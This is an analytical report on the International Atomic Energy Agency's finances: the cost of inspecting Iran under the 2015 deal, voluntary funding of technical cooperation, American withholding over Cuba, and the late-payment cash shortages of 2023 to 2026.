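A permanent nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, followed in July 2015. It allowed inspectors to visit uranium mines and mills and continuously monitor where Iran made and stored centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium (UN News, *UN atomic energy watchdog will need more than $10 million a year*, 2015). Amano, then Director General, estimated the cost at €9.2 million a year. World Nuclear News' *Amano seeks extra funding to manage Iran agreement* breaks this down into €3.0 million for the additional protocol and €6.2 million for checking Iran's other commitments.

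Amano made the request while the agency was running short of money for the interim agreement. Donors had been providing €800,000 a month, and The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says needs more money to implement Iran nuclear deal* reported that this funding would run out at the end of September. The agency also needed another €160,000 a month to prepare for the permanent deal. DW's *IAEA requires more money for Iran nuclear work* (2015) reported that the agency expected the deal to cost it about €140 million in total. At €9.2 million a year, that would cover about fifteen years.

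In August 2015 the Board authorised the agency to check Iran's compliance with the nuclear deal, "subject to the availability of funds". Ordinary safeguards in Iran had no such condition, because the agency is legally bound to carry them out. If donors had refused to fund the checks on the deal, the agency could have stopped them without breaking its obligations. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) reported that donors gave the full amount for 2016.

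With the deal in force, Iran became the most expensive country to inspect after Japan. The agency had 18 nuclear facilities and nine other locations there under safeguards. The IAEA Bulletin (June 2016) put the agency's budget for Iran at 2.3 times the level before the interim agreement. If the €9.2 million accounted for the whole increase, ordinary inspections there had cost about €7 million a year before 2014.

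According to GAO's earlier *Nuclear Nonproliferation* report, on preparations for the deal, the agency planned to move 18 experienced inspectors from other divisions to its Iran task force. It could use donors' money to hire and train replacements, but until they were trained, other countries would have fewer or less experienced inspectors.

### Moving part of the cost into the regular budget

In 2016 donors paid for all the extra work in Iran, including inspectors. This conflicted with the rule that only the regular budget pays for inspectors, so the agency planned to use the regular budget from 2017 for the additional protocol and the inspectors needed for the deal, at €5.2 million a year. The additional protocol cost about €3.0 million of this, so the inspectors probably cost about €2.2 million. Donors would still pay for the rest of the extra work.

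| | Extra cost a year, € million | Regular budget | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| 2017 to 2019, as planned | 9.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 2025 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

According to the Director General's August 2025 report to the IAEA Board, the regular budget's share of the cost in 2025 was 56%, almost exactly what the agency had planned nine years earlier. Members had therefore accepted part of the cost as a lasting obligation but had not taken on a larger share.

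Iran appears in two places in the 2026 budget. Verification under its safeguards agreement and additional protocol gets €10.5 million, all from the regular budget. Checking its commitments under the 2015 deal gets €2.3 million from the regular budget and needs €4.6 million from donors. The total is €17.4 million, and donors are to provide 27% of it. (The €10.4 million in the 2025 report is a different sum, which covers only the additional protocol and the 2015 deal.)

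The money for the 2015 deal comes under a budget line called "Other Verification Activities", which has €3.2 million from the regular budget and €5.0 million to be raised. The rest of the line, €0.9 million from the regular budget and €0.3 million from donors, keeps the agency ready to return to North Korea, where it has no inspectors. The agency uses this money to follow the country's nuclear programme, train staff and plan for different ways inspections might resume.

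Donors still pay for part of the Iran work, so the agency has to keep asking for money. In its *U.S. Statement* (2023) to the Board, the United States offered €1.0 million for the coming year, said the agency needed €2.2 million, and urged other countries to provide the rest. In May 2025 the agency had pledges that would last until the end of the year, and three months later it had enough to last until the end of January 2026. Inspectors could therefore be doing work meant to last for years with only a few months' funding.

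### Costs since the attacks of June 2025

Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the agency has had no access to the damaged sites since. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged ones, Director General Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). But in February 2026 they stopped all fieldwork in Iran because of renewed fighting. That June, Grossi reported that they had since carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr nuclear power plant (IAEA, 2026).

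The agency's task in Iran has also changed. On 20 November 2025 the Board adopted a resolution, reproduced in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), in which it asked for reports on Iran's safeguards agreement and on relevant Security Council resolutions. Inspectors now have to verify, among other things, that Iran has suspended enrichment, which the 2015 deal had allowed within limits.

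The budget plan for 2026 and 2027 dates from July 2025, a month after the attacks, but still includes a request for money to monitor the 2015 deal in both years. The budget therefore does not make clear what inspecting Iran now costs.

Some costs must have fallen, because inspectors who can't enter Iran don't need flights and hotels there and send fewer samples to the laboratory. But the agency still has to pay its staff, study satellite images and keep equipment ready. It plans to spend about €1.2 million a year on North Korea, where it inspects nothing, which gives some idea of the minimum. The minimum for Iran would be much higher if the agency wants to keep a full team available.

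If inspectors regain access, inspections could cost more than they did before the attacks. The agency has not verified 440 kg of highly enriched uranium since June 2025 and has lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material is and what has happened to it. Before the attacks, inspectors could use seals, cameras and earlier measurements to confirm that material had not moved. Now they would have to find it, measure it again and try to reconstruct what happened in between. They might also need new equipment, and some sites would be damaged and possibly dangerous. No one can estimate the cost reliably without knowing the condition of the sites and how much access Iran will allow.

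### Do adversaries' payments make inspections partial?

Some of the governments that fund inspections in Iran are its adversaries. The United States offered money for monitoring in 2023 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites less than two years later. An inspected state could argue that an agency dependent on such donors will inspect it more strictly than other countries, or favour findings the donors want.

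In November 2025 Iran's foreign ministry said the Board's resolution was the result of American and European pressure and a "misuse of the Agency to apply political pressure on Iran", Iran International reported. The ministry was objecting to how governments used their votes, and Iran would probably have made the same complaint even if the regular budget had covered every inspection.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that donors don't decide what inspectors do. Inspectors get their powers from Iran's safeguards agreement and, for the work on the 2015 deal, from commitments that Iran accepted. GAO's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016) describes the agency using its existing authority and carrying out additional activities that Iran had agreed to. Donors could pay for those activities but not add to them. This reply has been stronger since the regular budget took over the inspectors' costs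 in 2017 than it was when donors paid for everything.

The Board also approved the work, so the Secretariat and a few donors did not arrange it privately. In November 2025 and June 2026, the Board praised the agency's efforts on Iran as "professional, independent and impartial". That praise won't persuade Iran, which accuses the Board of acting under Western pressure. The agency's record is better evidence of its independence, because the agency contradicted the United States, its largest contributor, over Iraq in 2003.

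Another reply is that donors don't get to see confidential inspection data in return for their money. Confidentiality matters because a hostile government could use such data to choose targets. But support programmes involve governments more closely in the work than a simple payment would. American laboratories, including one run by the US Air Force, belong to the network that analyses the agency's samples. Experts paid by governments have worked on data evaluation inside the safeguards department. Confidentiality therefore depends on how well the agency controls what these people and laboratories can learn, and outsiders can't easily check that.

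Suspicions of bias extend beyond Iran. The agency now plans inspections around a country's possible routes to a weapon, and pays less attention to the size of each facility on its own. Officials from one member state told GAO that this left too much to the subjective judgement of IAEA staff. An American national laboratory helped develop software that sets technical targets for planning inspections, partly to reduce human bias. The software may make decisions more consistent, but its origin makes it unlikely to reassure governments that suspect American influence.

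Moving the remaining €4.6 million into the regular budget would help only to a limited extent, because the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany already owe 38% of that budget. If the four also provided all the voluntary money for Iran, they would pay 54% of the total cost of inspecting it. With everything in the regular budget, their share would be 38%, and the other members, including China, Russia and Iran itself, would owe the rest.

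The move would add 1% to the regular budget. The United States would pay about €1.2 million of it, close to what it offered voluntarily in 2023, so cost alone does not explain why members have left the arrangement as it is. But while the budget is frozen, the agency would have to take the €4.6 million from other programmes.

### What inspected states pay

Charging inspected states would also reduce the need for donors, but the agency recovers very little from them. It expects to recover €1.5 million under certain safeguards agreements in 2026, slightly less than the €1.6 million budgeted for 2025. The 2026 amount is under 1% of the regular budget for verification and less than a tenth of the planned cost of inspecting Iran. The budget lists it with other reimbursed work, such as printing and medical services.

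Most countries pay for their own inspections only through their assessed contributions. If a country builds a plant that is costly to inspect, its share does not rise as a result. The United States voluntarily covers some of the cost of inspections on its own territory, and gave $750,000 in 2022 for safeguards at Department of Energy sites.

Charging each country the full cost of its inspections would put the expense on those that create the work. But if inspections depended on that payment, a government that wanted to avoid scrutiny could delay them by paying late, and the agency would need other members' money to inspect anyway.

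## Technical cooperation and the developing countries' side of the bargain

Safeguards take the largest part of the compulsory budget, but many members joined the IAEA for help with cancer treatment, crops, pests or water supplies. The IAEA told its Board that the technical cooperation programme supported 151 countries and territories in 2024, 36 of them among the least developed. The Group of 77 regards the transfer of nuclear technology to developing countries as the agency's main statutory function, but governments fund the projects voluntarily.

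Part of the reason is that the Statute does not allow assessed contributions to pay for the equipment and services that recipients get. Changing this might require an amendment, and members have not even brought into force the amendment allowing two-year budgets.

The other obstacle is cost. Moving the €98 million sought for the voluntary fund into the regular budget would raise that budget by 22%, and the governments that would pay most of the increase have just refused a 3.8% increase to cover rising prices.

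### The Technical Cooperation Fund

Each year the General Conference adopts a target for voluntary contributions to the Technical Cooperation Fund, on the Board's recommendation. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) sets the target at €98 million, and the plans for 2026 and 2027 keep that figure. The Secretariat multiplies the target by each member's base rate to get its indicative share. For 2024, the shares were €24.0 million for the United States, €14.1 million for China and €960 for Grenada.

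Members then pledge and pay. The "rate of attainment" is the amount they pay divided by the target. The figures below, in € million, come mainly from the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). The last column shows extrabudgetary gifts for technical cooperation, which donors make outside the Fund.

| Year | Target | Pledged | Paid | Rate of attainment | Gifts outside the Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
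| 2016 | 84.5 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 93.5% | 18.7 |
| 2017 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 98.7% | 21.7 |
| 2018 | 85.7 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 92.6% | 17.2 |
| 2019 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 95.4% | 12.3 |
| 2020 | 88.1 | 81.6 | 81.4 | 92.4% | 44.1 |
| 2021 | 89.6 | 86.4 | 85.5 | 95.5% | 23.5 |
| 2022 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 97.7% | 35.6 |
| 2023 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 91.3 | 97.5% | 30.7 |
| 2024 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 91.2 | 95.0% | 34.1 |
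| 2025 | 98.0 | | about 97.6 | 99.6% | lower than in 2024 |

The 2025 rate comes from the Group of 77's *Statement of the G-77 and China* (2026). The €92.1 million planned for core projects in 2026 is based on a rate of 94%. If members paid at the 2025 rate, the Fund would have about €5.5 million more.

Payment into the Fund has improved a great deal since the 1990s. In 1996 the United States provided about 32% of members' payments, and GAO wrote that the programme depended on a few countries, including Japan, while many others gave nothing. By 2024 the US share was 26%. The rate of attainment rose from 75% in 2003 to 96% in 2007, which the State Department partly credited to a "due account" mechanism that the IAEA has used since 1995 to get recipients to pay.

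Some governments treat their share almost as a debt. *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2024*, Global Affairs Canada's entry in the Canadian register of grants, calls the payment a "voluntary assessed contribution" that fulfils Canada's "financial obligations".

Fifty members paid nothing for 2024. Five of them (Spain, Chile, Iran, New Zealand and Colombia) should have paid €3.2 million of the group's €3.7 million total, including €2.0 million from Spain. The other 45 had shares averaging about €10,000. Cameroon, by contrast, gave more than five times its share. The number of members paying in full rose from 82 in 2023 to 111 in 2024, but the rate of attainment fell because it depends on a few large contributors.

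The money also comes late. By mid-September 2024 only 33 members had pledged for 2025, according to the IAEA's *Report on Contributions Pledged to the Technical Cooperation Fund for 2025* (2024). In November 2025 the Group of 77 complained that the year's rate was low compared with earlier years. The rate ended the year at 99.6%, so a good deal of money must have arrived in the last six weeks.

Recipients also pay a charge towards their own projects. For some, this charge is larger than their share of the Fund. In 2024, for example, the IAEA billed Belarus €147,000, about four times its indicative share.

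### Projects that wait for a donor

A project starts with a proposal from a government. The Secretariat screens it and helps develop it, a committee of the Board considers it, and the Board approves the whole programme in November, normally for two years. Most projects are small; in 2009 the State Department put the average at about $150,000.

The Board approves more projects than the Fund can pay for. The unfunded ones are called "footnote a/" projects, and a donor can pay for a particular one directly. The Group of 77's *Statement of the G-77 and China* (2025) puts the cost of these projects at €69.3 million for 2026 and €57.1 million for 2027, together 64% of the Fund's targets for the two years.

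Even if all of the €35.0 million in extrabudgetary money expected for 2026 went to the waiting projects, about half of their value would still be unfunded. The agency's €758.9 million plan does not seem to include that unfunded half, since it covers only the money the agency expects to receive for technical cooperation.

The list is an imperfect measure of need. A government loses nothing by having an extra project on it, so some entries may be low priorities. But the Secretariat also discourages governments from asking for much more than they got before. For 2028–2029, the IAEA advised members to use the Fund's allocation for the previous cycle as their reference budget for new national projects.

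### The budget talks of 2025

The same working group negotiates the regular budget and the targets for the Technical Cooperation Fund, so the Group of 77 can respond to a request for more safeguards money by asking for more development money, as it did in the 2003 bargain. It consistently demands "sufficient, assured and predictable" funding, and it cites growth in the regular budget as one reason to raise the Fund's target.

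Talks on the 2026 and 2027 budgets opened on 24 February 2025. At the second meeting, the Group of 77 (2025) insisted that savings must not harm technical cooperation or upset the balance between "promotional and non-promotional activities". In May, the Group of 77 (2025) told the Board's budget committee that the regular budget should reflect the "equal importance" of promotion, safety and safeguards.

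The operational regular budget for 2026 gives €171.4 million to safeguards and €127.3 million to promotion, which covers nuclear power, nuclear techniques and the management of technical cooperation. Safety and security get €42.8 million. Adding the €129.1 million for technical cooperation projects brings promotion to €256.4 million, well above safeguards. Large contributors can therefore argue that the balance already exists. The Group of 77 can reply that safeguards funding is compulsory while most of the project funding is voluntary.

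Members eventually froze both the regular budget and the Fund's target. If the target had risen by the 3.8% a year originally proposed for the regular budget, it would have reached €101.7 million in 2026 and €105.6 million in 2027. Linking the two gave the group a claim to a share of any growth in safeguards spending, but members agreed to no growth in 2025.

The Fund's target had not closely followed the regular budget in better years either. From 2016 to 2024 the regular budget grew by 20% and the target by 14%. In 2023, when members raised the regular budget by 4.9% to offset inflation, the target rose by only 2.9%.

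In November 2025 the Group of 77 said there was an "urgent need" for higher targets, then joined the consensus on the programme. Blocking the programme would have held up its own members' projects, and blocking the regular budget instead would have risked the funding for the staff who manage them.

Higher targets would also cost China more than they used to. If the Secretariat still applies base rates, China's indicative share rose from €14.1 million in 2024 to about €18.9 million in 2026. A target large enough to cover all the projects awaiting funding for 2026 would add about €13 million to China's share.

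### Named initiatives

Contributors to the Fund can't choose what it pays for. An American official told GAO that the United States gives up control over the money once it has paid. The State Department asks the agency to favour parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when allocating the American contribution, but nobody can trace that contribution to particular projects.

The Fund also spreads its money thinly, supporting work in 18 technical areas in 2007. American officials wanted it to set four or five priorities. IAEA officials agreed in principle but told GAO that they had to respond to what members requested.

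A donor that wants to focus on one problem therefore has a reason to give outside the Fund. The United States began the Peaceful Uses Initiative in 2010 to raise extrabudgetary money for civilian nuclear applications. Later initiatives are narrower. Rays of Hope supports cancer care, Atoms4Food supports food security, and ZODIAC helps countries detect animal diseases that can spread to people.

Rays of Hope started in Africa in 2022 and has since expanded to every region. By June 2026 it had 18 "Anchor Centres", which help train specialists and build up cancer care in their regions. Eleven are in Group of 77 countries. The group praises the initiative and, in the same set of statements, warns that extrabudgetary contributions "cannot be a reliable source of funding".

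In 2007, when most of the money for technical cooperation came through the Fund, human health already took 28% of spending, more than any other field. Donors therefore did not impose cancer care as a priority on reluctant recipients, though they may have changed which health projects go ahead, and how soon.

The initiatives can also attract donors outside the Fund's system of shares. In 2009 IAEA officials told GAO that they would not seek private partners for technical cooperation, because they expected the effort to outweigh the benefits. By 2026 the Group of 77 was welcoming partnerships with companies and international financing institutions under Rays of Hope.

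European governments give through both channels. In June 2026 the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, said that EU members and the European Commission had together contributed more than €26 million for 2025. It also asked the agency to set clearer priorities, avoid duplication and use indicators that outsiders can verify. In 2009 GAO complained that the agency didn't systematically check whether projects lasted after its support ended. A donor who shares that worry may prefer one visible programme to a fund that supports hundreds of small projects.

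### The American deduction for Cuba

A government that objects to particular recipients can also withhold part of its payment to the Fund. The United States has done this for much of the time since 1981. From 1981 to 1993, American law required the State Department to deduct a share because the Fund helped Cuba, Libya, Iran and the Palestine Liberation Organization, according to GAO's *IAEA’s Nuclear Technical Assistance for Cuba*. Congress exempted the IAEA from this requirement in 1994.

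Three years later GAO suggested that Congress could require the deduction again if it wanted to show its disapproval. Congress did so for certain projects in Cuba, and for projects in Iran if the State Department found that they conflicted with American non-proliferation goals or served as a cover for acquiring sensitive technology.

The deduction has very little effect on the country it targets. Suppose the Fund has €100 million and spends €1 million in Cuba. The United States, which provides a quarter of the Fund, withholds €250,000, its share of that spending. If the agency spreads the loss across all recipients in proportion to spending, Cuba loses €2,500 and the others lose €247,500.

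For 2024 the United States pledged €23.7 million, €336,000 (1.4%) less than its indicative share. The IAEA gives no reason, but a deduction for projects in Cuba would explain the shortfall. If the United States deducted a quarter of the cost of those projects, the shortfall would correspond to about €1.3 million of projects, close to the average of $1.25 million a year that Cuba received from 1997 to 2007.

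In 2009 GAO argued for going further. It asked Congress to consider a deduction for Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all then on the American list of state sponsors of terrorism, as a matter of principle and to make American policy towards them more consistent. GAO found that the four had received $55.7 million in technical cooperation over those eleven years. The American quarter of that would be about $14 million.

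The State Department strongly opposed withholding US money. It said that the projects would continue anyway, that developing countries would be angry, and that the United States could hardly press others to pay in full while not doing so itself. It also feared losing support for the agency's investigations of Iran and Syria. Neither side had changed its position by the time of GAO's 2011 testimony.

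GAO had a stronger case when it criticised the lack of information about proposed projects. American laboratories screened 1,565 proposals between 1998 and 2006 for the risk that they could help a weapons programme, but had only the title for 97% of them. The laboratories flagged 43 proposals, and the IAEA approved 34 of those. In all but one case, GAO couldn't establish whether the State Department had followed up the concerns. GAO found no project that had contributed to a weapons programme, though the IAEA restricted its access to the internal reviews.

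Decisions by other members and by the Security Council had more effect on individual projects, and governments did not have to deduct anything from the Fund to achieve this. In 2006 the IAEA declined Iran's request for help with a heavy-water reactor at Arak after the United States and others objected that the reactor could produce plutonium for weapons. After the UN Security Council imposed sanctions that December, the Director General identified 22 projects in Iran that had to stop or needed case-by-case approval.

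### Is development work short of money?

The Group of 77 says that resources for technical cooperation have not kept up with the number of countries receiving it. The comparison below starts in 2016, with amounts in € million.

| | 2016 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | 359.3 | 432.6 | +20% |
| Fund's target | 84.5 | 96.0 | +14% |
| Contributions to the Fund | 79.0 | 91.2 | +15% |
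| Gifts outside the Fund | 18.7 | 34.1 | +82% |
| All resources for technical cooperation | 101.6 | 135.4 | +33% |

Technical cooperation as a whole grew faster than the regular budget. If the Fund's target had kept pace with the regular budget, it would have been about €102 million in 2024, €6 million more than it was. Gifts outside the Fund grew by €15 million over the same period. On these figures, funding projects from the regular budget would have left developing countries better off only if donors had kept giving as much on top.

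The growth figure depends on the years chosen. Measured from 2020, when gifts jumped in the first year of the pandemic, total resources grew by only 5%. Resources fell again in 2025, even though members paid almost all of the Fund's target.

Projects also face problems that more money alone would not solve. The agency's internal auditors found that national and regional projects ran systematically late, that slow procurement was the leading cause, and that some successful pilot projects never grew into larger ones.

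Members pay nearly all of the Fund's target, and they pay it more reliably than they pay the regular budget. The charge that voluntary funding starves development work is therefore too broad. But members have set the target well below the cost of the projects they approve. At 2% inflation a year, the 2016 target would have needed to reach €103 million by 2026 to keep its purchasing power.

### Do named initiatives bring in new money?

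Gifts outside the Fund averaged €17.5 million a year from 2016 to 2019 and €33.5 million from 2022 to 2024. Most of the increase looks like new money, because the Fund's average rate of attainment rose slightly, from 95.1% to 96.7%. That rate should have dropped if donors had moved money from the Fund to the initiatives.

This has two problems. First, the yearly totals combine every kind of gift, so they don't show how much any one initiative raised. Second, contributions to Rays of Hope fell across the agency in 2024 while gifts for technical cooperation rose by €3.4 million, so something else must have been bringing in money.

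The other difficulty is that donors may have held down their contributions to the Fund earlier, when they negotiated its target. A government that plans to spend €5 million on cancer care can argue for a lower target, and could then pay its share in full while still having shifted money from the Fund to its preferred cause. The rate of attainment would not show this, but the slow growth of the target is consistent with it.

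The new money is also harder to plan with. Between 2020 and 2021, gifts outside the Fund fell by 47%, while the largest yearly fall in contributions to the Fund since 2016 was 6%. A hospital can use a single gift to buy a radiotherapy machine, but it needs money every year for the people who run and maintain it. If a donor stops giving, the recipient government has to find that money or hope the Fund can provide it.

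## Unpaid dues from 1982 to the cash crises of 2023 to 2026

Governments are legally obliged to pay their assessed contributions, but not to give to the Technical Cooperation Fund. Yet the budget funded by assessed contributions is the one that keeps running short of cash. Grossi warned the Board about this in September 2023, November 2025 and June 2026.

Some members withhold their dues to press an organisation to change something they object to. Others intend to pay but do so months late. A reserve or a loan can cover a delay, but neither helps for long if the money isn't coming. The Secretariat can't always tell which it is facing, because a government may hold back a payment without saying whether or when it will pay.

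### Refusing to pay over Israel and Palestine

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor under IAEA safeguards. Arab states and their supporters sought to punish Israel at the General Conference in September 1982. Suspending a member takes a two-thirds majority, but rejecting a delegation's credentials, the papers that entitle it to take part, takes only a simple majority. The conference narrowly rejected Israel's credentials.

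The American delegation walked out. The United States suspended its participation and payments while it reviewed whether to stay in the agency, and Congress made further payment conditional on an assurance that Israel could take part fully. The United States returned in February 1983, after the agency confirmed that Israel remained a full member.

Withholding worked, partly because the demand was narrow. The agency could meet it with a statement about Israel's status, without cutting its budget or changing its programme. The governments that had outvoted the United States in September also had no plan for replacing about a quarter of the budget. The episode influenced American law, and Congress still ties at least some of its IAEA funding to Israel's right to take part in the agency's work.

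Two other American laws could stop payment without any decision by the president. A 1990 law bars money for the UN or any of its specialised agencies that gives the Palestine Liberation Organization the same standing as member states. A 1994 law bars both voluntary and assessed contributions to any "affiliated organization" of the UN that grants full membership to a group without the internationally recognised attributes of statehood. The IAEA is not formally a specialised agency, so the 1994 law is the greater risk.

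These laws stopped US payments to UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, as soon as its members admitted Palestine in October 2011. The United States was responsible for 22% of the budget, the largest share. It lost its vote in UNESCO two years later, left at the end of 2018, and rejoined in 2023 after Congress had allowed an exception. UNESCO went about twelve years without the US contribution, and Palestine remained a member throughout.

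Palestine is not a member of the IAEA. The Board would have to recommend its admission and the General Conference would have to approve it, each by a simple majority, whereas even a 1% budget increase needs two-thirds. If Palestine were admitted and the United States applied the 1994 law, the agency would lose €109.8 million a year at 2026 rates, a quarter of its budget. The other members would have to pay a third more to replace that money.

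Whether Washington would apply the law depends partly on how the IAEA is legally classified. The United States kept funding the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention after Palestine joined the convention in 2018, but that body is independent of the UN. The argument that the law doesn't apply would be harder to make for the IAEA, which reports to the UN General Assembly and belongs to the UN system.

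### Why American dues arrive late

Assessed contributions normally fall due on 1 January. The US fiscal year begins the previous 1 October, so Congress could in principle have the money ready in time. But in the early 1980s the Reagan administration moved US payments to most UN bodies into the following fiscal year, which made one year's budget look smaller. No later administration has fully reversed the change, because catching up would mean paying two years' dues out of a single budget.

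For the dues of 2026, the usual sequence would be:

1. The American contribution falls due in January 2026.
2. The fiscal year that normally supplies the money, 2027, begins on 1 October 2026.
3. Congress approves spending for that year, and the administration releases it to the State Department.
4. The State Department pays the agency, at least nine months after the due date.

The third step often takes longer than it should. Congress had not finished its spending bills when fiscal 2027 began, and *The Topline* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's newsletter on the American budget, reported that stopgap funding would run out on 11 December. A stopgap usually releases money in proportion to the time it covers. This one covers 72 days, about a fifth of the year, so the State Department may be unable to pay large annual bills in full before Congress acts again.

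Approval by Congress no longer guarantees payment either. In late September 2026 President Trump proposed cancelling $810 million that Congress had approved, a few days before his authority to spend it expired. This manoeuvre, called a pocket rescission, lets an administration hold money back until the deadline passes. GAO concluded that the law doesn't allow it, and the administration disagrees. According to Steptoe, the Supreme Court let a $4.9 billion pocket rescission go ahead in 2025 but did not rule on whether the practice is lawful.

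The agency can plan around a payment that comes every autumn much more easily than around one that may come in November, the following spring or never.

### China pays in instalments

China's recent delays look different. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said on 1 July 2026 that China usually pays its UN dues in instalments and would probably pay a portion in the coming months. China then owed about $430 million to the UN's regular budget and the United States about $2 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026).

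The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) publishes what each large contributor has paid, which makes the difference easier to see. It bills members partly in dollars and partly in euros. By 31 August 2026, its five largest contributors and France had paid the following shares of that year's bill, according to FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026).

| Country | Dollar part paid | Euro part paid | Debts from earlier years |
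|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0% | 0% | $90.3 million and €58.3 million |
| China | 61% | 100% | None |
| Japan | 100% | 100% | None |
| Germany | 100% | 0% | None |
| United Kingdom | 0% | 0% | None |
| France | 100% | About 1% | None |

China was behind on one part of one year's dues, while the United States had paid nothing for 2026 and still owed more than a year's dues from before. British and European governments were also late, but they owed much less, all of it for the current year.

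The FAO and the IAEA are separate organisations, and a government can treat them differently. But The Korea Times column of September 2026 described the same two countries as increasingly late in paying the IAEA. A delay by both at once is far more dangerous there than a delay by only one.

Suppose the agency begins 2026 with its €15.2 million reserve intact and spends €36.8 million a month, and every member except the United States pays in January. By a rough calculation, the cash would last until about mid-October, two weeks into the new American fiscal year. If China also paid nothing, the cash would run out in early August.

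The timing of China's payments matters more now that China owes a larger share of the IAEA's budget. The increase that took effect in 2026 is about €20 million, enough to fund the agency's work for roughly sixteen days.

### The warning of September 2023

In September 2023 Grossi opened a Board meeting by saying he did not know whether he would "be able to open the shop in one month". Members owed more than €200 million, nearly half of the annual regular budget, and 44% of them were behind on their payments, "including the major donors". He said that without payments the agency would be unable to pay salaries or keep the lights on, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*.

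He had asked the UN Secretariat and other agencies how they were doing and heard that none was in a similar position. The only similar episode he could cite at the IAEA was in 1995. He also thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency "use some money in a creative way", which had got it through that month.

He did not explain what this meant. He probably meant that the United States let the agency spend money it had given for other purposes on ordinary running costs. If so, the largest late payer also helped to relieve the shortage. The agency would have needed its permission, because a donor that earmarks a gift decides whether to lift the conditions.

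The agency stayed open, and it appears to have used 98.2% of its regular budget in 2024, based on the EU's later comparison of 2024 with 2025. Whatever went wrong in 2023 therefore did not lead to large cuts the following year. Members' debts at the end of 2024 must also have been well below €124.2 million, because the EU called the rise to that figure in 2025 "significant and unprecedented".

The €200 million of 2023 is consistent with this because Grossi gave that figure in September, before American money usually arrives, whereas the €124.2 million comes from the accounts for the whole of 2025. Members normally pay most of what they owe in September by the end of the year, but at the end of 2025 they still owed the equivalent of nearly a third of that year's assessed contributions.

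### The shortage of late 2025

By November 2025 Grossi was again describing a serious cash shortage, which he attributed to late payment. The European Union's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025) said that all 27 EU members had paid in full for 2025 and every earlier year.

The US government shutdown may explain some of the timing. It lasted from 1 October to 12 November 2025 because Congress had not approved any spending, and the agency would normally hope to receive American money in those weeks. But the shutdown can't fully explain debts that were still unpaid at the end of December.

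According to the EU, the audited accounts for 2025 showed that the agency's overall financial health was stable, and its auditor, the head of India's national audit office, gave them a clean opinion. But the EU also warned of "a serious liquidity risk". The agency can be financially stable and still risk running out of cash because unpaid dues count as an asset in its accounts. Members are legally bound to pay them, and most eventually do, but the agency can't use the money to pay its staff until it arrives.

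The agency had also used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, slightly more than the year before. Late payment therefore caused anxiety and probably some rescheduling in 2025, but the agency still carried out nearly all of its budgeted work. More seriously, it entered 2026 with little cash to fall back on, at the start of a two-year freeze.

### Cash until mid-August

In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reported that more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had paid nothing towards that year's regular budget. It called full payment "the only way to prevent the looming liquidity crisis".

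Most of the members that hadn't paid can't have made much difference to the agency's cash. The 120 members with the lowest rates owe €8.5 million in total, enough to fund the agency for about a week. The date Grossi gave is close to the early August date in the rough calculation above, in which only China and the United States fail to pay. This doesn't prove that both had paid nothing, because the agency began the year with old debts to collect and was cutting its spending.

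The UN gave almost the same warning that month about its own, separate budget. According to the UN's *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time*, its top management official told a General Assembly committee that the UN had enough cash to meet its legal obligations only until mid-August. The shortages coincided because both organisations depend on the same two countries for more than 40% of their dues.

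By July the UN had pushed back the date in its cash warning to the end of August. Such dates often slip because managers postpone bills and some members pay after hearing the warning. The IAEA also got past mid-August, and its General Conference met in September as planned. On 9 September, the Korea Times column still described the financial crisis as "ongoing". Either some members had paid or the Secretariat had put off spending, and probably both, but it isn't clear who paid or how much.

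The agency's survival in 2023 and 2026 is weak evidence that Grossi overstated the danger, because a warning that brings in money will look exaggerated afterwards. It does show he had more ways to make the cash last than his starkest remarks suggested. Governments that have heard three such warnings in three years may also begin to take them less seriously.

### Which organisations Washington chooses to pay

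In August 2026 the Trump administration notified Congress that it planned to pay the UN $725 million, plus $125 million for peacekeeping. ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026) put the total debt at about $5 billion. These figures exclude dues to the IAEA, which bills the United States separately. A September 2025 spending plan is a better guide to how Washington treats the agency. It listed what the United States still owed various organisations for that fiscal year and how much of it the administration would pay.

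| Organisation | Still owed, $ million | Planned payment, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget | 269.6 | 0 | 0% |
| FAO | 117.6 | 78.2 | 66% |
| NATO | 81.9 | 81.9 | 100% |
| Organization of American States | 35.2 | 17.6 | 50% |
| IAEA | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100% |
| World Trade Organization | 28.5 | 28.5 | 100% |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | 20.7 | 20.7 | 100% |

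The administration was clearly choosing between organisations. It fully paid NATO and the two organisations that check for nuclear and chemical weapons, but gave the UN itself nothing more. The IAEA's $33.3 million was just over a quarter of what the United States owes it each year, so the agency had probably already received most of the US contribution for that fiscal year.

This fits a long American habit of treating the IAEA more favorably than the UN, which persists in Congress. One supporter of a House spending bill for fiscal 2027 told the chamber that it contains nothing for the UN's regular budget, but that exclusion doesn't cover the IAEA's separate dues.

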